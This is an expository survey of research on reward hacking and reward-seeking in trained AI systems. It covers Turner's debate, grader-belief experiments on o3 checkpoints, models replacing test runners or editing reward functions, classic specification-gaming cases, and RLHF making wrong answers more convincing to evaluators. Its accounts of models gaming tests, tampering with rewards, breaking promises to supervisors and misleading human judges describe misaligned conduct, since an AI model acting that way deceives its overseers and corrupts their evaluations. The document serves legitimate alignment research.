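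AlphaZero can't settle this for either side, because winning is both its task and its reward. Turner's definition requires a choice between the two, such as a chance to have a win recorded without actually winning, and no legal chess move offers that. The critics have shown that a planner can pursue what its reward measured, but not that it would pursue the reward number itself if the two differed.

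### A policy that learns to follow the reward

Another reply applies to model-free methods, the case Turner discusses, because they can train a policy that tracks reward by itself. Suppose a simple network with no input must choose between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. It learns to pull left. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left forever. Turner describes this kind of policy, which has a habit that reward strengthened during training.

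A recurrent network, which carries information from one step to the next, can be given the history of its own rewards as input and trained by the same method in a setting where the levers swap from time to time. If its weights are then frozen and the levers swap again, it pulls the wrong lever a few times, gets no reward, and switches levers. No training took place after the swap, so the policy itself must be using reward to decide what to do.

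This policy may not be searching, since a short rule that switches levers after enough failures would behave in much the same way with far less computation. It also isn't clearly a reward optimizer, because the task here is again to collect the reward. But the example shows that training can reinforce a habit of looking for whatever gives reward. Readers of Turner's essay therefore can't infer "the policy only has habits" from "the training algorithm only reinforces".

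Modern language models have read about reinforcement learning before they are trained with it, and a capable one may have an accurate idea of how its developers train it. It could then seek reward as a means to some other goal. In one thought experiment, aliens train a human captive to predict alien text and perform brain surgery on the captive after each mistake. The captive would work hard to score well, and would copy from an answer key if the aliens left one out, without valuing the score for its own sake. Critics added that if reward becomes that important as a means, it might also become an end, because nobody has shown that a learning system keeps the two apart.

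Training on varied tasks also pushes a policy toward aiming at its reward. A robot trained only to collect trash can do well with collecting trash as its goal. A model trained on mazes, sonnets and software has no single subject to aim at, and one of the few things its tasks share is that something scores the result. Turner raised this point himself in 2022, while noting that the same training also strengthens the ability to do each task.

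### Two meanings of "reward hacking"

By 2025, language models were often gaming their tests, and people asked Turner whether this had refuted his 2022 forecast. He drafted a post conceding part of the point, but in a December 2025 essay he argued that the phrase "reward hacking" had covered two behaviors since 2016. In reward optimization, a system tries to raise the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function so that it always returns the largest possible number. In specification gaming, it finds an unintended way to score well at the task, such as writing the expected outputs into a program instead of solving the problem. Turner's forecast concerned reward optimization, and he says that the behavior observed in language models is almost purely specification gaming.

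He did withdraw one of his old arguments, which was that a system would have to start wanting reward early in training for that to become its main goal, but wouldn't yet know what reward is. That may be true of a robot trained from scratch. Language models know the concept before reinforcement learning starts, so they may already have thoughts about reward that training can strengthen.

This is one reason he now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022. He also worries that models have learned from their training data the stereotype of a clever AI that always seeks reward, and may act it out. He now thinks it would be fairly easy to deliberately make a language model prioritize reward, perhaps just by telling it to. But he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce a reward optimizer unprompted.

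Turner wrote that he would be proven wrong if someone published a result in which a system trained by reinforcement learning, when it had to choose between getting more reward and doing the task, chose the reward more than 70% of the time across varied tasks. The behavior would have to come from standard training, without instructions or demonstrations that taught it. The system would also have to try to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. A separate, harder prediction concerns whether the result would hold in a model that had never read about misbehaving AI, or whether another credible analysis could show that reinforcement learning alone was responsible.

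The condition about influencing the signal is stricter than the 2022 definition. Under that definition, a model that always chose whatever it expected to score well, to the detriment of the task, would count as a reward optimizer even if it never touched the scoring. Such a model would not settle whether Turner's prediction is correct. Gaming the task and attacking the signal can also overlap. One reader pointed out that if the task is to make some function return a low value, tampering with the function does both. Another suggested asking instead how far along the causal chain from the system's action to the recorded number the interference occurs.

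The main evidence Turner cites for his forecast is an experiment by Anthropic. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained versions of Claude on a series of increasingly gameable environments, then tested whether the models would edit their own reward function without having been trained to do so. By Turner's count, Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials, although the reward function was obviously broken. Denison and colleagues, however, called the rate small but not negligible, and thought it striking that gaming easy environments had led to any tampering at all.

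Turner's reading is the more natural one for forecasting what systems will mainly pursue. But rewriting the scoring code is only the crudest way to pursue reward. A model could instead look for whatever would score well and do that, without editing any code. Turner acknowledged in December 2025 that researchers lacked experimental data on reward optimization without tampering. He added that a model's written reasoning couldn't fill the gap, because a sentence about getting a higher reward might be a loose way of talking about doing well, an imitation of stories about AI, or a reference to reward as a means to some other end.

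### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, July 2026), by researchers at OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, examines how far a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output. When the developers' intentions and the grader's rewards agree, a model that follows one behaves the same as a model that follows the other, so the researchers made the two conflict.

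The researchers changed the model's beliefs by further training, because capable models tend to recognize a disagreement stated in the prompt as a test. When a prompt set the grader's taste in code against the user's, GPT-5.5 treated it as a test and wrote the code the user's way. For the training, the researchers generated thousands of fake documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, about which style of code the grader prefers. The documents never show an AI acting on these preferences, since a model might just copy the behavior.

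The first version of the experiment failed. The researchers had trained test models to please one particular authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, and expected only documents about that authority to have much effect, but documents about other authorities worked about equally well. When a model trained to please the leadership learned that EU law favored a certain style, it inferred that the leadership did too.

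The remedy was to give the model two opposed beliefs at once. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers style f and that some other authority, D, prefers the opposite. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is the rate at which a copy uses style f, the measure is

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, D prefers not-f) − logit R(grader prefers not-f, D prefers f)

where logit R is the logarithm of R/(1 − R). A positive value means that the model sides with the grader. The logarithm keeps the measure useful for styles that a model already uses almost always or almost never.

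The styles were neutral Python choices, such as single or double quotation marks. The other authorities were users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, an invented EU law. On models with a known loyalty, the method usually gave the right answer. It failed mainly on the user-pleasing model, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers blame that model's training, partly because the model they started from, GPT-OSS 120b, already leaned toward the grader.

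They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved stages, of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The model's tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, rose from the early checkpoints to the late ones, whichever authority the grader conflicted with. The model's choices changed little when the conflict was between two other authorities. The rise was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two, and the researchers don't know why.

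They also tested a more serious behavior than the use of quotation marks. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but the job then turns out to be impossible without it. In one condition, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that insists on honesty. In the other, they described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that insists on finishing the task. The odds ratio in the last column is calculated from the percentages.

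| o3 checkpoint | Broke promise when grader rewards finishing | Broke promise when grader rewards honesty | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | About 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | About 68 |

Before this extra training, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as in the 87% condition. Learning that the grader rewards honesty led it to keep its promise, even though the leadership supposedly wanted the task finished. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern. In one transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against deception, worked out that the grader's tests would fail if it obeyed, and broke the promise.

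The result supports Turner's logical point but weakens his forecast. If reward were by definition the goal of every trained policy, the early checkpoint would have followed the grader, as the late one did. But the late checkpoint is more than a set of habits that past rewards strengthened. Like the network with the two levers, it changed its behavior to suit what was rewarded, and it did so after only reading about the new rewards.

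This still doesn't decide Turner's prediction, because none of these tests let a model get reward without doing the task. The code worked whichever quotation marks the model chose, and the model that broke its promise did so to finish the job. The tests also didn't look for attempts to tamper with the reward. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, so the captive among the aliens would also count as reward-seeking.

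The evidence has other weaknesses, most of which the researchers point out. It comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short tasks, and the checkpoints without safety training may behave differently from the o3 that OpenAI released. An untested authority might influence the model more than the grader does. Differences between the sets of fake documents could favor the grader, but the documents were the same for every checkpoint, so these differences can't easily explain the rise. The extra training might also have changed the models in ways nobody checked.

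### Hacks without much drive

Højmark and colleagues also applied this method to models that had learned to cheat. Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had trained GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5 on coding tasks with exploitable tests, and both had learned to alter the test files. On one of the style choices, the average gap in the grader's favor was larger in the trained models than in the originals, rising from 33 to 86 percentage points for GPT-OSS and from 2 to 15 for Kimi. Since the fake documents never mentioned the exploits, the researchers concluded that the models had picked up a broad tendency to satisfy graders.

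*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reaches a more modest conclusion about the same two base models. Joey Yudelson and Vladimir Ivanov trained the models by reinforcement learning alone and never told them that exploits existed. They varied the tests so that no single trick would work everywhere, but GPT-OSS found one that did. It replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success.

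The trained models could sometimes invent new hacks. One new environment timed a long calculation, and the experimenters expected the model to use more processors than it was allowed. Instead, it did the calculation before the clock started. In other tasks the models were oddly passive. In a maze task, the model seldom looked for the file containing the reward function, though it exploited the file when it did. Often a model tried the first exploit it thought of and then stopped, even when it had misunderstood what would earn the reward.

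Yudelson and Ivanov argue that a general drive for reward would have raised scores fairly evenly wherever reward could be gamed. Instead, scores rose mainly in tasks that resembled training or made the scoring obvious. Their best guess is that training produced a set of hacks and a mild preference for using them. These results are good evidence that training produces exploits, but weak evidence that reward becomes the policy's goal.

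The two studies may conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Højmark and colleagues gave the models a belief about what the grader wanted and measured whether they acted on it. Yudelson and Ivanov mostly left the models to find this out for themselves. A model that follows the grader's wishes when it knows them, but makes little effort to discover them, would produce both results. This is a guess, and neither team states whether the two studies used the same models.

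Yudelson and Ivanov also looked for misbehavior beyond cheating, because some earlier experiments had found that models that learn to cheat become deceptive or hostile in unrelated situations. They tested for sabotage, faking good behavior and cooperation with malicious users, and found essentially nothing new in the trained models. They also tried to provoke such misbehavior by adding a prompt midway through training that forbade reward hacking in the strongest terms, hoping that a model that kept disobeying would come to see itself as bad. Hacking dipped but soon recovered, the models' written reasoning never mentioned the prohibition, and the wider tests still showed nothing.

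Other experiments have had different results. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, trained openly available models to hack and found some wider misbehavior, though not consistently. Unlike Yudelson and Ivanov, they told some of their models about the hacks beforehand, in prompts or synthetic documents. Anthropic had found stronger and more consistent effects in 2025, also with models that knew about the hacks in advance. Yudelson and Ivanov suspect that telling models about hacks beforehand may teach them to think of reward hacking as a single trait of bad AIs, whereas their own models just learned tricks. They also acknowledge that their training may have been too short and that almost all of it was software engineering.

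## Did the systems in the classic specification gaming examples search for their exploits?

People still talk about examples of specification gaming from long before language models learned to alter test files, such as a racing boat that never finishes its race and a program that pauses Tetris to avoid losing. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, keeps the best-known catalogue of cases, which she and her colleagues discussed in *Specification Gaming: The Flip Side of AI Ingenuity* (2020).

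Catalogue entries give the goal and the exploit but seldom explain how the system was built, so the systems sound as if they studied the rules and found a loophole. The original reports do explain this, and they often show whether the finished system searched for the exploit or the training process had already found it.

### The boat, the brick and the claw

CoastRunners is a boat-racing video game in which players earn points for hitting targets along the course, but none for getting closer to the finish. OpenAI put the game in an internal benchmark, assuming that a high score would go with finishing the race. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) reports that the trained agent instead steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way around the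 track, yet it scored 20% more on average than human players.

The boat could produce this planned-looking timing without predicting anything, because holding a circle of the right size is enough to meet the targets as they reappear. A policy that found a rough version of the circle by chance would score higher as the fit improved. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, who wrote the post, don't name the algorithm or describe the network. They mention no search during play, but we can't tell from their account whether the network looked ahead internally.

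The case of the upturned Lego brick is better documented. Popov, Heess and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, trained a simulated robot arm to pick up one brick and stack it on another. Their method trains two networks. The critic estimates how much reward will follow if the arm makes a particular movement in a particular situation. The actor receives the positions of the arm and the bricks and outputs nine numbers, which set the speeds of the arm's joints and fingers. Training adjusts the actor toward movements that the critic scores more highly. The finished controller needs only the actor, so the comparison of better and worse movements happens during training.

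Random movement almost never stacks one brick on another, so the arm learned nothing from a reward for stacking alone. The researchers added smaller rewards for reaching the brick (0.125) and lifting it (0.25), compared with 1 for the finished stack. The famous case, which the paper describes in part of one sentence, came from a trial version in which the program calculated the grasping reward from the wrong reference point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. A point on the underside, for instance, rises when the brick turns over.

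Another failure in that sentence sounds even more like foresight. The arm didn't stack the brick it was holding, because it would have lost the grasping reward before it earned the stacking reward. The critic could have produced this behavior during training, because its estimates cover the reward for the rest of the attempt. If letting go led to lower estimates, the actor would learn to hold on.

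The claw comes from a project in which people judged the behavior. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which was better. They fitted a reward model to the answers with the rule

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(R1) / (exp(R1) + exp(R2))

where R1 and R2 are the total rewards the model predicts for the two clips. The researchers then trained the policy on these predictions, as in RLHF. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the same work, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects. It placed its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping.

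OpenAI's post described such policies as ones that "trick the evaluators". But the policy's only inputs were its observations, and the evaluators' answers affected it only by changing its weights. If early movements sometimes left the claw in front of the object, evaluators would have preferred those clips, and training would have made the position more common. For simulated robots, the paper used a policy gradient algorithm, which has no search step at run time. The post doesn't describe the claw's network.

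Christiano and colleagues asked for new comparisons throughout training, and they report that this stops a policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model. This works when people can see that the model is wrong, but the people judging the claw were wrong too, so more comparisons of the same kind would have confirmed the mistake. OpenAI addressed this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made it easier for evaluators to judge depth.

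### Creatures, programs and a very thick lens

An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, scores each one with a "fitness function", copies the best with small random changes, and repeats. It doesn't calculate a gradient. The fitness function is the proxy and the algorithm is the base optimizer. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers who work with such algorithms. In many of them, candidates scored well on the fitness function without doing what its designer intended.

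In work from 1994, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures made of connected blocks, each with a simple neural network driving its joints. He wanted them to move across the ground, so he scored their average speed over a ten-second test. At first he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over. If a ten-meter pole topples while its foot stays put, its midpoint moves five meters sideways, which averages half a meter per second over the test. Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump and scored them by the greatest height their center of gravity reached, and some of the high scorers were towers that never moved.

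GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving variants of their code and scoring each variant by how many tests it passes. Given a sorting program that sometimes failed, it produced a version that always returned an empty list. The tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, so an empty list passed. In other experiments, the score measured how closely a variant's output matched the correct output stored in text files. One variant deleted the files. The scoring program then had nothing to compare against and gave every variant a perfect score, whatever its output.

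Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted networks that could learn within their lifetimes which objects were safe to eat. They rewarded or punished each network for what it ate and changed which objects were edible every generation. Surprisingly, some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their inputs. The researchers had presented food and poison in strict alternation, so a network could get every choice right by eating every other object.

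One of these exploits arose through mutation and selection, though it looks like deliberate deception. Charles Ofria was studying self-copying programs and wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster. His system tested each new mutant in isolation and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Copying speeds stayed flat for a while and then rose anyway. Ofria found that the test always used the same inputs, and the programs had evolved to stop copying when they received them, which Lehman and colleagues call "playing dead". No program had to know that a test existed. The test deleted fast mutants unless they happened to stop copying on those inputs, and the ones that survived outbred their rivals.

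A passive object can still be the product of a thorough search for the wrong thing. Christian Gagné and colleagues evolved an optical system that met its formal specification and beat two families of supposedly optimal designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 meters thick.

In a 1997 tournament at the University of Texas at Austin, the losing programs did most of the searching. Students in an AI class wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board, and most of these programs searched through possible moves. One entry was an evolved neural network that took the board as input and output a move. Its move encoding let it choose extremely distant squares, and opening with one won many games because opponents enlarged their internal boards to include the square, ran out of memory and crashed. The board gave the network no information about its opponents'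 memory, so it could not have worked out this exploit during a game, and the strategy had evolved because it won earlier games.

### A million points in Q*bert

Q*bert is an Atari game in which the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained a network with about 1.7 million weights to play it, using an evolutionary method from the 1970s. In each round, the algorithm makes 798 copies of the network, adds random noise to the weights of each, and has each one play. It ranks the copies by score and moves the weights toward the best 50:

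new weights = old weights + σ · (w1·ε1 + w2·ε2 + … + w50·ε50)

Here ε1 is the noise that produced the best score, ε2 the noise behind the second best, and so on, and σ sets the size of the noise. Under the paper's formula for the multipliers w, the best copy counts for about 8% of the step and the fiftieth for about 0.02%. Only the ranking matters, so a copy that wins by a million points has no more influence than one that wins by ten.

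The method found two exploits. In one, the agent stops trying to finish the level and jumps off the platform when an enemy is next to it, so that the enemy follows and dies. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent loses a life but earns enough points for an extra one, then repeats the cycle. Lehman and colleagues, whose co-authors include Chrabaszcz and Hutter, say instead that a known bug keeps the game from counting the lost life. In the other exploit, the agent finishes the first level and then hops around seemingly at random. For reasons the researchers couldn't explain, the game doesn't move on to the next level. The platforms blink and the score climbs toward a million. The previous record was about 24,000.

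At each decision, the network outputs a number for each possible joystick action, and the agent takes the action with the highest number. An image classifier picks its label the same way, so if this counts as a search, it is a tiny one that image classifiers also perform. Nothing in the training requires the numbers to predict anything. Another family of Atari-playing networks comes closer to searching, because its outputs estimate the reward that will follow each action. Even those networks produce only one estimate per action and don't have to generate a sequence of moves.

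The results also suggest that the network was repeating a routine. The researchers ran the trained network 30 times, varying only the starting conditions, for instance by having it wait up to 30 moves before playing, and it scored low in 22 of the games. A planner that knew about the bug should have been able to reach it from a slightly different start, although a weak planner might also fail. Only one of three five-hour training runs produced an average score in the hundreds of thousands, so finding the exploit also took luck.

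Agents the team trained on other games showed little foresight. In Seaquest, the agent dived to the bottom and shot left and right until it ran out of oxygen. In Alien, it picked up an item that made it invincible and went to where the enemies appeared, but it couldn't detect when the invincibility had worn off.

### The program that paused Tetris

Tom Murphy's program did search while it ran. His 2013 paper, *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings*, described a general method for playing Nintendo Entertainment System games. The paper appeared on April 1 at a humorous conference, but Murphy insisted that the work was real and published the code.

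The method has two parts. One program infers what counts as winning from a recording of a person playing. Murphy assumed that winning always means some number in memory going up, such as the score, the level or the player's position. One number isn't enough, because the level number in Super Mario Bros. falls from 4 back to 1 when the player enters a new world. The program therefore looks for ordered lists of memory locations and compares their values the way a dictionary orders words, so that world 2, level 1 ranks above world 1, level 4. It collects many such lists and gives more weight to those that rose most between the start and the end of the recording.

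A second program then "searches for sequences of button-presses", as Murphy puts it. It plays on an emulator, software that imitates the console exactly, so the same inputs always give the same result. The program can try some inputs, see how they change the numbers in memory, go back, and try others. It can't try every sequence, because the controller's eight buttons allow 256 combinations per frame, and at 60 frames a second there are about 10^144 ways to play a single second.

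The program played Tetris badly. When the blocks had piled up and the next piece would have ended the game, it paused the game and never resumed it. Pausing scored better than the alternatives on Murphy's measure because it kept the numbers in memory where they were, while losing would presumably have reset some of them.

The program found the pausing exploit during play, by comparing what would happen after different inputs. It had not learned to pause from rewards in earlier games. Its measure was as flawed as Sims's measure of speed.

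### Counting the cases

The table lists the cases with their methods and proxies. "Not built in" means the method includes no search at run time, but nobody reported examining the network for one.

| Case | Method | Proxy | Exploit | Search while running? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Reinforcement learning, algorithm not named | Game score | Circles in a lagoon | Not reported; network not described |
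| Lego brick | Reinforcement learning with actor and critic | Partial reward for grasping | Flips the brick | Not built in |
| Claw | Reinforcement learning on human comparisons | How the grasp looks on video | Blocks the camera's view | Not built in |
| Sims's creatures | Evolution | Average speed over ten seconds | Fall over | No |
| Krcah's jumpers | Evolution | Height of center of gravity | Tall tower that stands still | No |
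| Sorting repair | Evolution of programs | Tests passed | Returns an empty list | No |
| Output matching | Evolution of programs | Closeness to stored answers | Deletes the answers | No |
| Food and poison | Evolution of networks | Correct choices | Alternates without looking | No |
| Ofria's self-copiers | Evolution of programs | Copying speed in a fixed test | Stop copying during the test | No |
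| Lens system | Evolution | Formal optical specification | Lens over 20 meters thick | No |
| Tic-tac-toe | Evolution of a network | Games won | Distant move crashes opponents | Not built in |
| Q*bert | Evolution of a network | Game score | Repeats a bug for points | Not built in |
| Tetris | Programmed search | Memory values that rose in a recording | Pauses forever | Yes |

Only the Tetris program certainly searched while it ran. Seven of the other twelve systems, including the tower, the lens and the program that returns an empty list, had nothing in them that could search. In these seven cases a base optimizer found the exploit, and the finished system only carried it out.

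The other five are neural networks, and nobody reported examining their internals. Training can in principle build some look-ahead into a network, and later researchers have probed other game-playing networks for it. But the network steering the boat could have looked a few moves ahead without having discovered the lagoon that way. In all five cases, the exploit had already earned high scores during training, so even a network with some look-ahead would have been repeating behavior that training had strengthened. To show that one of these networks searched for its exploit, someone would have to put it in a new setting and observe it finding a loophole that training had never rewarded.

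The count doesn't measure how common each kind of system is. Lehman and colleagues chose the stories they thought best from 90 submissions, and people retell these cases because they are strange or funny. The table shows that a system can exploit a proxy without searching, but not how often systems that search exploit one.

Blind variation readily finds exploits because they are often easier to reach than the intended solutions. One of the stories includes a measurement of this, although the behavior in it wasn't an exploit. Richard Watson and Sevan Ficici evolved small wheeled robots to drive toward a light. They expected the robots to keep correcting their heading, which is the textbook solution, but many spun toward the light in loops. Only a tiny share of the possible settings produced the textbook behavior, which needs a delicate balance, while a very large share produced spinning. Falling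 over is likewise much easier to find by chance than walking.

### Are these systems too simple to matter?

Crude mistakes in toy simulators don't explain all of these examples, because some of the measures came from experts. William Punch evolved low-energy arrangements of carbon using what Lehman and colleagues describe as a well-vetted model of the forces between carbon atoms, supplied by a group of physicists. The algorithm put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists corrected the model, the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration. The developers of Q*bert were unaware of the blinking-platform bug after decades of people playing the game, though they had worked on a different version. Random variation will test cases that an expert would consider too silly to rule out.

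A stronger objection is that capable systems find their exploits differently. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a report from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) says that early systems found high-scoring behavior "more or less by accident" and that training then reinforced it, whereas many cases from 2026 look deliberate and premeditated. If that is right, we may learn little from a falling tower about a model that can read its own test code.

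It still shows that the older route exists, and greater capability doesn't close it. Developers still train capable models by strengthening whatever scored well, and ChatGPT's goblins spread that way in 2026. The same kind of failure can also happen without reinforcement learning. Rogero cites a 2018 study in which John Zech and colleagues trained a model on labeled chest X-rays to detect pneumonia. The model learned to recognize scans from hospitals with higher rates of pneumonia, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Like the network that ignored its food, it had learned a regularity in the data instead of the task.

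The objection is right about the scale of the evidence. None of the trained systems in the table had to complete a long series of steps in an unfamiliar environment, and their exploits seldom did more damage than wasting an experiment. The exploits were also fragile. The Q*bert agent usually failed from a slightly different start, and the network that alternated between eating and not eating would have been wrong about half the time once the researchers shuffled the objects. By contrast, Murphy reports that his searching program worked on dozens of games without modification, though it played some of them terribly.

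## Does training on human approval teach language models to mislead their evaluators?

The robot claw fooled people because the camera angle made it look as if it were grasping its object. A language model can fool its evaluators in many more ways. For example, a person with a few minutes to judge a wrong answer may approve it because it is well written. Training that rewards whatever people approve may therefore make wrong answers more convincing. "Misleading" also suggests intent, which makes this a hard case for the idea that training alone can produce a Goodhart failure.

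### Correctness, approval and the training reward

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three rewards: correctness, human judgment and the training reward. Designers want correctness, but establishing it can take several experts with no time limit. Developers usually collect human judgment instead, from individuals who are short of time. The training reward imitates human judgment automatically, for example with a reward model.

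The overoptimization experiments of 2022 showed that raising the training reward with RLHF can stop improving quality, but they used a model as the judge. Wen and colleagues asked whether real people would be fooled. These people don't judge the policy's answers during training, so an exploit learned from the training reward would also have to work on them. That could happen if the reward reflects people's weaknesses, such as a liking for assertive answers.

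They chose two tasks with known correct answers. QuALITY is a set of reading-comprehension questions on passages of about 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The researchers kept two answers per question, the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and the model had to choose one and argue for it. APPS is a set of programming problems with an average of 34 tests each, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

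For QuALITY, the team tried two reward models, one trained on human verdicts on arguments about such questions and a more general one trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors pick the better of two answers. For APPS, they had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest APPS tests. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly checked programs by writing a few simple tests. It agreed with the evaluators about as well as they agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

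The team trained two models with 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for the questions and DeepSeek-Coder for the programs. They then paid people to judge outputs from before and after training, without telling them which were which, and paid more for correct verdicts. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question and could refer to the passage. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own tests.

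| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| QuALITY, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| APPS, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three set-ups. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the rise. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators ended up wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin. They tried at least as hard after training. The readers used their full three minutes both times, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

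### How the wrong answers became convincing

Before training, the model often undermined its own wrong answers. It might start by defending choice A and end by defending choice B, or invent evidence that had nothing to do with the question. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics that an evaluator cited as a reason for agreeing.

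The trained model's wrong programs were harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators who couldn't follow a program had to rely on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of them. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the official APPS tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%, but its clearer structure made the mistake easy to find.

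Wen and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to predict the evaluators' tests. A simpler explanation is that training rewarded programs for passing easy tests, and the evaluators also wrote easy tests. A model that had learned to get the easy cases right would pass both sets of tests without predicting what the evaluators would write.

When the team trained models directly on correctness, correctness rose, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs grew much less than it had under the flawed rewards. The problem therefore came from the training reward, not from reinforcement learning in general.

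### The reward model never saw the story

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, had planned to build on this experiment. They reran the QuALITY task with the general reward model and, as in the original, training reward rose while accuracy fell. But they noticed that their trained policies gave the same letter about 98% of the time, A in some runs and B in others. The starting model that Wen's team had published already answered B 88.5% of the time.

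The cause was in the code, which gave the reward model the question, the two answers and the policy's argument, but not the story. It gave the policy only the first 482 tokens of the story. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened stories, and it judged that in 86% to 88% of cases the shortened one didn't contain enough information to answer the question. So the policy usually couldn't find the right answer and the reward model couldn't recognize it, but training could still make the arguments sound better.

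An appendix table in the 2024 paper omits the passage from the inputs of both the reward model and the policy, although the policy saw part of the passage. The paper never discusses the omission.

Chandna and colleagues then gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model. To do this, they replaced Llama 2 with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts. They also had the policy reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's prompt to explain which quotations an outside check had matched to the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas the original policy had ended at about 50%. The training reward also rose, and the hacking disappeared.

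They didn't rerun the human study, the task-specific reward model or the programming experiment. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and they had an academic budget. They found that the code cut off roughly a third of the programming problems and limited programs to 384 tokens, which might favor dense code. In the December 2025 version of the critique, however, they wrote that they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the programming result. They call their evidence partial but think the bugs alone threaten the paper's conclusions.

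They attribute the hacking in the simulated experiment entirely to the missing text, which goes further than their results support. When they took the text away again but kept the new model and prompts, accuracy stayed close to guessing and the hacking still didn't return. Changing the model or the prompts was therefore enough to remove the hacking, though they didn't test which of the two mattered. As they point out, the original result looks fragile either way.

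Their measure of hacking also works poorly in this case. They count it as hacking when the training reward rises while accuracy falls, but the accuracy of a policy that guesses between two answers can fall almost no further. Its arguments could become more misleading without the measure changing, and only a new human study could have detected that.

### The original team's reply

In a statement published with Chandna and colleagues' 2025 critique, Wen's team said it had deliberately built the flaws into the reward models to simulate flawed supervision, and had never prompted, fine-tuned or rewarded the model to deceive people. The team said it withheld the passage because real people can't check a long text in a few minutes. It added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that an exploitable reward doesn't make the resulting deception intentional. It accepted that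 intentionality is a matter of degree and that others might draw the line elsewhere.

This argument defends the reward model better than it defends the policy. Hurried supervisors might not read the whole story, but that doesn't justify hiding most of it from the model that has to answer the question. Even the hurried evaluators in the study had the passage. The paper also presented its pipeline as standard practice, in contrast to earlier experiments that produced misleading models on purpose.

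The QuALITY results therefore show that a model can learn to fool people when its judge is badly informed, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary RLHF. The programming result has held up better, but mainly because nobody has published a corrected rerun. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. One of them, Micah Carroll, helped lead an earlier study that demonstrated such an incentive with simulated users.

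### A judge that sees the whole problem

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) reports a Google DeepMind experiment that avoids the missing-text problem. The researchers trained a policy on competition-style mathematics problems using RLAIF, which is RLHF with an AI in place of the human rater. The judge, a weaker model, read the problem and the policy's written solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The share of favorable votes was the reward. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself, so it had some ability to tell right from wrong answers.

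The policy still exploited the judge. Its accuracy on new problems peaked at 72.6% and then declined while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts became less accurate. A policy trained with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3% accuracy.

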